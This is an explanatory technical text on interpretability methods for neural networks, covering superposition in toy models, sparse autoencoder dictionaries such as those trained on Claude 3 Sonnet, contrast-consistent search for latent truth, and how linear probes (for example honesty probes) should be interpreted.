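Superposition relies on the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, d, even though at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. Two random directions in a space with 10,000 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or −0.01. A network could therefore give each of a very large number of features its own direction, though these directions would overlap slightly.

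Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The toy model compresses the list into a shorter activation with d entries and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

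Each column of W, written w_i, is the direction of one feature. Before the bias b and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is

w_i·h = ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is *interference*, the false reading caused by other features whose directions overlap with w_i. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its *importance* I_i:

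L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Importance stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

Without the ReLU, superposition never helps the model. Representing a feature reduces the model's error, but overlap with other features increases it, and the model does best by giving each of the d most important features its own dimension and ignoring the rest. The ReLU makes superposition useful by setting negative readings to zero. If one feature is fully active and its overlap with an inactive feature is −0.5, the squared error on the inactive feature is 0.25 without the ReLU and zero with it. A negative bias lets the ReLU also remove the error from small positive overlaps.

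These remedies work best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If five features are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half of the time.

Two features in a single dimension show how sparsity and importance interact. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is independently active with probability p. The model can give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are active, because h is then zero and both seem absent. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the average loss is (1 + I)p². If the model drops the second feature instead, the loss is Ip.

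At p = 0.1 and equal importance, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 0.02, and dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.10. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the loss is 0.011 with sharing and 0.010 with dropping, so dropping is slightly better. With the same difference in importance at p = 0.05, sharing is better again, with a loss of about 0.003 compared with 0.005. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, letting it share the dimension and giving it the dimension to itself.

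This small example also shows that a linear probe can do poorly even when the activations contain the information. Shi and colleagues calculate that when the features are equally common and have opposite directions, the best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU reading explains 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01.

### Five features in two dimensions

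Elhage and colleagues also gave the toy model five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the model represented the two most important ones at a right angle and ignored the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

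Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of cos 72°, or 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. Suppose the five features are deception, legal language, cookery, computer code and French, in that order around the circle. The table shows the readings for a text in which only deception is active, and for a French contract, in which legal language and French are active but deception is not. The bias is −0.31 in both cases.

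| Feature | Angle | Only deception active | After bias and ReLU | Legal language and French active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Legal language | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Cookery | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Computer code | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| French | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

For the deceptive text, the bias removes the interference exactly. It also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but the next layer could scale that back up. For the French contract, the interference on deception adds up to 0.62, which is more than the bias can remove. The two features present in the text disappear, and only deception remains.

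A larger bias wouldn't solve this. A bias of −0.62 would remove the false reading, but it would also reduce the reading for a real deception to 0.38, and it still wouldn't recover legal language or French. The directions for legal language and French add up to (0.62, 0), the same activation as a text in which deception alone has a value of 0.62, so no decoder could tell the two texts apart.

Only non-neighbours, pairs with one feature between them, cause this error. If neighbours such as deception and legal language are active together, their overlap raises both readings to 1.31, the bias brings them back to 1, and the other three readings are zero. If the features are independent and each is active 10% of the time, two non-neighbours are the only active features in about 3.6% of texts. That may be acceptable in exchange for three extra features, but a different arrangement wouldn't avoid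 the overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps of any five directions of length 1 in two dimensions must add up to at least 7.5 (counting each pair twice), and the pentagon has exactly this total.

The pentagon arrangement also makes neurons polysemantic. If the layer's two neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, the vertical neuron has a value of 0.95 for legal language and 0.59 for cookery, so a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would find both contracts and recipes.

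### The cleaner outputs of a collapsed classifier

A collapsed classifier can also represent more classes than it has dimensions, but without false positives. In the earlier example, the class means for cars, trucks and dogs were 120 degrees apart in a layer with two neurons. A picture of a car gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0 without a bias. In a fully collapsed classifier, all overlaps between class means are negative, so an example of one class never gives a positive reading for another.

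This arrangement still can't distinguish three equally active features from a blank input, because the three directions would cancel and the activation would be zero. But the classifier has one-hot labels, so training never requires it to identify three classes at once. Even if a picture contained a car and a dog, and their activations added up, the readings would be 0.5 for each and −1 for the truck.

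This works for at most d + 1 classes, because with more, at least one pair would have an overlap of zero or more. BERT's vocabulary has far too many tokens for its 768 dimensions, but a supervised classifier with as many classes would have the same problem.

The advantage is also limited to the labelled outputs. An image classifier with well-separated outputs can still have polysemantic neurons in its hidden layers, such as the one that responds to cat faces and car fronts.

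### Overlap between related features

The toy model's features were mostly independent, but features of real text often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied how this co-occurrence changes the geometry of the features. They trained the same kind of model on passages from Wikipedia, with one feature for each of 10,000 common words. A feature had a value of 1 if its word appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise, so the true feature values were still known.

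They found that interference between related words can help. Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.3 with the direction for "December". When a passage contains both words, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is correct. When it contains only "December", the reading is 0.3 instead of 0, but such passages are less common than they would be if the words were unrelated, and a negative bias can reduce the error.

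Relying on correlations also takes smaller weights than filtering out interference. When a model filters out interference, each feature direction has a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. When it relies on correlations, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200, so weight decay favours relying on correlations. In the experiments, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

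The names of the months formed a ring, as they do in some language models. The ring was already in the data, because months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages. This shows that overlapping directions don't necessarily mean the model has run out of dimensions.

If this also happens in language models, false readings are harder to interpret. Lies and legal language often occur together in training text, such as court reports, so a model might benefit from an overlap between its directions for deception and legal language. An honest contract could then get a raised deception reading even if the layer had spare dimensions. But Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a model that rebuilds lists of words, and a language model has a different task.

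### How many features can be active at once

A layer is limited less by how many features it can store than by how many can be active at once. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied when the toy model's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), is positive for the active features and zero for all the others, given features that are either 0 or 1.

How many features can be active at once depends on whether the model has to handle every combination. In a layer with d dimensions and n features, if the active features are random and the directions are well spread out, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to about d/ln n active features. If recovery has to work for every possible set, the limit is about √d, even when all the overlaps are equally small. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 724 and 100, but the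 theorems leave out constant factors, so the numbers only indicate how the two limits compare. The French contract is a failure of the second kind, because most texts in the pentagon example cause no problems but a few combinations do.

The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and others for one fixed linear map that must recover every feature to within a given error, for any set of k active features. Even if the feature directions can be chosen freely, the required width grows almost as fast as the square of k, so going from 10 to 20 active features takes roughly four times as many dimensions. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activation needs only about twice as many. For a fixed k, the number of stored features can still grow exponentially with width under either method.

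These results concern the worst case, and a probe for a single concept only has to work on the texts people use it for. But they suggest that a probe is most likely to fail on texts with many active features or unusual combinations of them. A deception probe tested only on short, simple statements might do worse on a long French contract.

### Do language models use superposition more than classifiers do?

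There is a good argument that language models use superposition more than image classifiers do. Superposition helps when there are many useful features and each is rare. An image classifier mainly needs features that distinguish its classes, whereas a language model can use features for almost any topic people write about to predict text, and most passages involve few of those topics. Elhage and colleagues also had the impression that neurons with a clear meaning are rarer in large language models than in some other networks, though the other causes of polysemanticity could also explain this.

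The most direct evidence from language models comes from their output weights. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output weights as the feature's direction. The directions of 50,000 tokens must overlap in a space of a few thousand dimensions, but a model could still represent only the common tokens well and give rarer ones short, almost useless vectors. They found that the models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions, and that the average squared overlap between token directions falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

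This shows that the tokens' directions are well spread out, but not that training arranged them specially, since random directions in d dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d.

The researchers then connected the overlaps to the finding that larger models make better predictions. In their version of the toy model, the loss also fell in proportion to 1/d when all the features were in superposition, for a wide range of feature frequencies. To test this in language models, they fitted the formula

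L = C/d^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. They found an α of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Doubling the width would therefore reduce the first term by about 47%, compared with a predicted 50%. This is consistent with superposition, but wider models usually have more layers as well, so the fit can't show that overlaps cause the improvement.

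The study also measured only the final output weights, where each direction corresponds to a token. The overlaps between these directions don't show how many concepts (such as deception) the earlier layers encode, or how much those concepts interfere.

Evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Shi and colleagues review several studies that looked for superposition through *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to make a network give the wrong answer. If features overlap, a small change to many of them could add up to a large false reading. In experiments with artificial data, Stevinson and others found that attacks on a small classifier stopped working when it had as many dimensions as classes and the directions were at right angles. In larger image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, narrowing a layer made the pattern of successful attacks match the overlaps between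 output directions more closely. This suggests that classifiers can also have harmful interference when they have too few dimensions, although these measurements, too, concern directions for labelled classes.

Studies of hidden layers have had mixed results on how resistance to attacks relates to superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. Activations from the versions that resisted attacks better were easier to rebuild, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and others used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network uses, and found that the number can increase when training makes the network more resistant to attacks. Neither method counts features directly, and the autoencoder may split or merge them.

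Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of their field, and Bricken and colleagues call it a potential cause of polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks but said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated features or accidents of training. To determine whether superposition explains why the neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, researchers would need to identify the layer's features, find their directions and check whether they outnumber its 512 neurons.

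## How can a concept be found and named without an answer key?

Researchers can find candidate concepts in a language model without labels and give them plausible names, but they can't calculate how many they have missed or misnamed. To calculate an error rate like the honesty classifier's, they would have to check their results against a complete list of the features that the model's activations encode. No such list exists, and a dictionary of human concepts can't replace it because the model's features may not match human concepts.

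A linear probe avoids this problem because a researcher chooses the concept and supplies the labels. But as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, probing can only find concepts that somebody was already looking for. Methods that work without labels need another way to pick out directions. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, and contrast-consistent search relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

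### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions (superposition), one can look for a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns such a set, called a dictionary, from the activations of a frozen language model.

The encoder turns an activation h into one number for each dictionary entry:

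f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + b_i)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions d_i, each multiplied by its number:

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Here the encoder weights e_i, the directions d_i and the constants b_i and c all come from training, which minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f_i to zero. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by halving f_i and doubling d_i, without changing ĥ.

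Suppose an autoencoder has learned the correct five directions for the pentagon in the previous section, each of length 1, for deception, legal language, cookery, computer code and French. Its encoder weights are 1.45 times these directions, every b_i is −0.45, c is zero and λ is 0.1. A text in which only legal language is active has the activation (0.31, 0.95). The entry for legal language is 1.45 × 1 − 0.45 = 1. The neighbouring entries, deception and cookery, are 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, or about zero, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, so the only loss is the penalty, 0.1.

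The French contract has the activation (0.62, 0). The encoder gives 0.45 for deception and zero for everything else, with a loss of about 0.07. The correct description, with legal language and French both at 1, would rebuild the activation exactly but have a loss of 0.20. So a wrong description can have a lower loss than the right one, even when the dictionary contains all the right directions.

### Naming an entry in Claude 3 Sonnet

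Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left the largest with about 12 million working entries.

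Researchers usually call the entries "features", although they still need to establish whether an entry matches a feature of the model. To name an entry, they start by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, nearly all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. But a name chosen this way could still be wrong, because the entry might also activate on other things or fail to activate on some mentions of the bridge.

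To check whether the entry also responded to other things, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts in which the entry was active. It scored how well each text matched the name, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Texts with strong activations consistently matched. Weaker activations also occurred for similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

Checking whether the entry misses mentions of the bridge is harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. As a basic test, the researchers used the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each language, the entry had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the dictionary's training data contained only text.

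Finally, the researchers fixed the entry at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is useful evidence for the name because the researchers had chosen the name from texts in which the entry was active, but tested it by intervening on texts in which the entry was inactive.

Tests like these can also lead researchers to change a name. Another entry responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which might suggest the name "typos". The researchers instead called it a code error feature because it also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that the program would have produced without the mistake. They suspect that many other entries represent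 other kinds of code errors, so even this name may be too broad.

The researchers picked these entries because they were easy to interpret or otherwise interesting, so they aren't representative. In a comparison of 100 random entries with 100 random neurons, descriptions written by Claude 3 Opus predicted activations better on average for the entries than for the neurons.

With millions of entries, most of the naming has to be automatic. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure. A language model reads up to 15 of the texts that activate an entry most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model is then given 100 texts, half of which activate the entry, and uses the description to predict which ones do. A score of 0.90 means 90% of the predictions were correct.

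This score is like a classifier's accuracy, except that the answer key is the entry's own activity. A high score therefore means that the description fits the entry, but not that the entry corresponds to anything the language model encodes as a separate feature.

### Missing concepts and split concepts

Researchers can look for gaps in a dictionary only by testing concepts they can list themselves. Templeton and colleagues tested the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% in their largest dictionary. For chemical elements and several other categories, a concept's chance of having an entry depended on how often its name appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working entries, roughly 80 times as many as their largest one had, to include a concept that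 occurs once in a billion tokens.

If a concept has no entry in the dictionary, the model may still represent it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an entry for large cities that aren't capitals and an entry for places in New York State would together pick out. Similarly, a model could encode a speaker's honesty even if no single entry represented it.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A classifier's designers choose how many classes it has, but nothing in the language model's training determines whether San Francisco should count as one concept or eleven. If an entry for honesty split in the same way, say into honesty in court and honesty between friends, a researcher would have to decide which of the resulting directions to call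 honesty.

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained the same kind of autoencoder several times from different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. So even when a direction has a good name, its presence in the dictionary can depend partly on chance.

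### Dictionaries with random parts

If the usual tests distinguish a model's real features from arbitrary directions, a dictionary of random directions should do badly on them. Korznikov and colleagues checked this on Gemma 2, using dictionaries with 73,728 entries. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they instead fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine which texts activate each entry. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

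The third version performed nearly as well as a fully trained dictionary. With one design, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained dictionary. With another, its average naming score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. It also did as well or better on a test of editing facts, in which researchers change dictionary entries to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

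However, this version isn't very random, because training could still change its directions a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still gain a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two unrelated directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

The fully fixed directions are a stricter comparison, and they did clearly worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, where trained dictionaries scored 0.72–0.74. But they did just as well when the researchers picked the single entry that best tracked a labelled property, such as a text's language or topic. In one comparison, both kinds of dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.70. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a given property by chance, so the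 editing test seems to be better evidence of learned features than the search for a single matching entry.

Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and others, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, so entries that are easy to interpret in such a model can't be concepts that arose in training.

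### Comparisons with ordinary probes

A dictionary could still be useful if its entries made concepts easier to detect, but the results so far are discouraging for concepts that already have labels. According to Chanin's summary, a 2025 study by Kantamneni and others found that probes fitted to dictionary entries did worse than logistic regression on the original activations, even when labels were scarce or partly wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. Wu and others found that steering with dictionary entries worked less well than prompting the model or adding the average difference between two groups of activations. A 2025 report from Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods on a probing task related to safety.

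Chanin's measurements give an idea of how well individual entries match labelled concepts. He used a dictionary with about 65,000 entries for Gemma 2 and 113 labelled datasets. Probes limited to one entry averaged 76.3% accuracy, and probes limited to five averaged 80.0%.

These comparisons arguably favour probes, because they use concepts that somebody has already labelled. A dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody thought to label, such as the code error entry. Shi and colleagues also argue that features found by such methods are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. These are good reasons to keep using dictionaries as a source of hypotheses, but they don't support the claim that a dictionary lists the concepts a model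 has.

### Searching for truth by consistency

If a concept has a special logical structure, that structure might take the place of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, using a method they called *contrast-consistent search*. If a yes-or-no question has a clear answer, exactly one of the two answers is right, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

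The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The researchers record the model's activation at the end of each text. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word itself. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

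L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes the smaller one toward zero, which keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer. If the question about cats gets p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two answers of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and a confident, consistent pair of 1 and 0 gives zero.

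Across ten datasets and five language models, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%. This suggested that the method might recover the correct answer from a model's internal representations even when its output is false.

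But the method still used a few labels. The loss is the same for the pair (1, 0) as for (0, 1), so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, which requires an answer key. They also described a way to decide without labels in principle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that someone still has to assemble questions with clear positive and negative cases.

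### Any feature can satisfy the test

The larger problem is that many other properties have the same logical structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the others. The property could be that a question has more than five words. Now define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

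[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

because h is always 0 or 1. This probe answers "yes" to every long question and "no" to every short one, and it has the lowest possible loss.

A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. For any set of questions, one can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The first term of the loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², then becomes (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which has the same value. The second term can change because it depends only on how close the probabilities are to 0, so the researchers used a corrected version that also accounts for closeness to 1. With that version, reversing a probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves the loss unchanged, so any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired set of answers.

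The theorems show that such probes exist, but the probes may not be linear, and training may not find them. The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair of texts. They tested contrast-consistent search from 50 random starting points, along with two standard methods that ignore consistency. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and the other grouped the data into two clusters.

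All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced their accuracy to chance (50%). PCA and clustering mostly separated the texts by the added word, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly. To satisfy the consistency term, a probe has to combine the word with the answer, for example by giving a high probability to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". Detecting "Banana" alone would not work, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information was still there.

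More natural additions had similar effects. When the prompt randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt explained that Alice always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for other topics, but the other two methods remained accurate. An instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, was less affected, and the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

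The name "Alice's opinion" is also uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's statement matched the word at the end of the text. They still expect the problem to affect better methods. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups or cultures believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

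*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) supports this expectation with tests of contrast-consistent search, PCA and newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods identified leaning well but correctness poorly, because leaning was the more prominent feature in the activations. Other tests used training sets of mostly correct answers, and questions with no objective answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

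### What artificial data can validate

Researchers can create an answer key by making up the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero, found 99.9%. The true directions were therefore recoverable, but the other three had learned different directions that still reconstructed the activations fairly well. When some features were much more common than others,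 as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses theory and further artificial data to reach a similar conclusion, that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

Artificial data can also show whether the tests work. Chanin used a model with 16,384 known features, some of which could be active only when a broader feature was also active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores a dictionary by pairing each of the dictionary's directions with at most one true direction and averaging the absolute cosines over the pairs. For example, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.6.

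Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data and also built a perfect one from the true directions and values. A widely used test, which measures how well removing certain entries corrects a biased probe, ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Tests based on probing followed the true score much better but did not distinguish well between good dictionaries. Probes using 16 entries detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for almost every trained dictionary, while the true scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So a probe can detect a known feature almost perfectly even when the dictionary's directions only roughly match the true ones.

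Failures on artificial data are more informative than successes. If a method can't find features in data that fit its own assumptions, we have little reason to trust its results on a language model. A method that succeeds may still fail on a real model, where related features occur together, some concepts form circles instead of single directions, and there may be no definite list of features to find. Artificial features also have no meaning in words, so they can't be used to test automatic naming. OthelloGPT is closer to the real case because it is a trained network and the board provides the right answer for every square. The network may also encode things other than the board, though, so checking against the board can't show that a dictionary is complete.

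## Why is a probe's direction not the same as a labelled feature?

A linear probe and the last step of a classifier are the same function, so it can seem arbitrary to call only the classifier's output a labelled feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write their linear probe as softmax(Ah + b), where each row of A holds the weights for one class. An engineer who adds an output layer, or *head*, to a frozen language model to make a classifier uses the same formula. Given the same labelled statements and fitting procedure, a researcher fitting a probe and the engineer would get the same weights.

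The objection is right about the engineer's product. If the company sells the language model and the head together as an honesty detector, the detector's output is a labelled feature, because people fitted it to honesty labels and users act on it. But it is a feature of the detector, not of the language model inside it. The model would write the same text without the head, whereas a supervised classifier has no output without its head.

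Whether the labels shaped the activations is a separate matter from whether the system's output passes through the labelled unit:

| System | Did honesty labels shape the activations? | Does the output pass through the unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty classifier trained from scratch | Yes | Yes |
| Language model fine-tuned together with an honesty head | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen language model with an honesty head | No | Yes, for the detector |
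| Language model that a researcher probes for honesty | No | No |

### Training the head and the network together

Fine-tuning changes the network because the loss also has a slope with respect to the activation:

dL/dh = (p − y)w

When the network is frozen, the training algorithm doesn't use this slope. During fine-tuning, it passes the slope back to the earlier layers, which change so that the representations of honest statements move along w and those of dishonest statements move the other way.

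The text with activation (4, −3) from the first section had a reading of 0 along w = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe gave it a probability of 0.27. If the annotators marked it "honest", the slope is −0.73w. A step of size 1 against the slope would move the activation to (4.44, −2.42), raising the reading to 0.73 and the probability to 0.43. (Real training adjusts weights, which also affects other texts' activations.) Over thousands of statements, such steps can strengthen a weak honesty direction or create one that wasn't there. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the pretrained model encoded.

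Fine-tuning can also remove information that the new labels don't require. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model that first learns from unlabelled recordings. In the original model and a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, probes identified the speaker more accurately towards the later layers. In a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, the probes became less accurate towards the later layers, presumably because the same words need the same transcript whoever says them.

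### From a good score to a claim about the model

When a probe predicts honesty well, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a concept of honesty and uses it. That conclusion requires several things to be true:

1. The probe predicts the labels of statements that it wasn't trained on.
2. It does so by reading the activations, and not by memorising which label goes with which word or speaker.
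3. It reads honesty, and not something that usually accompanies honesty.
4. The model itself uses what the probe reads.

The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people mean when they say that a system represents something: its internal state carries the information, the state holds the information in a usable form, or the system uses the information. A linear probe tests for the second. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear formula can't extract it until later parts of the visual system have processed the signals. A state can also hold information that is easy to extract but has no effect on what the system does.

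### Has the probe memorised its labels?

A linear probe in a space with d dimensions can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples all lie on one hyperplane. With 768 dimensions and 769 statements, it could reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if every label were decided by a coin toss. Researchers therefore test probes on new statements, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels would score about 50%.

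Testing a probe on new statements is not enough of a safeguard if the training and test sets share some of their content. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. The probe could memorize each word's label, such as noun for "dog" and verb for "eat", even if the activations encoded only the word's identity.

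Hewitt and Liang measured this with a *control task*. They gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first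 layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The researchers suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

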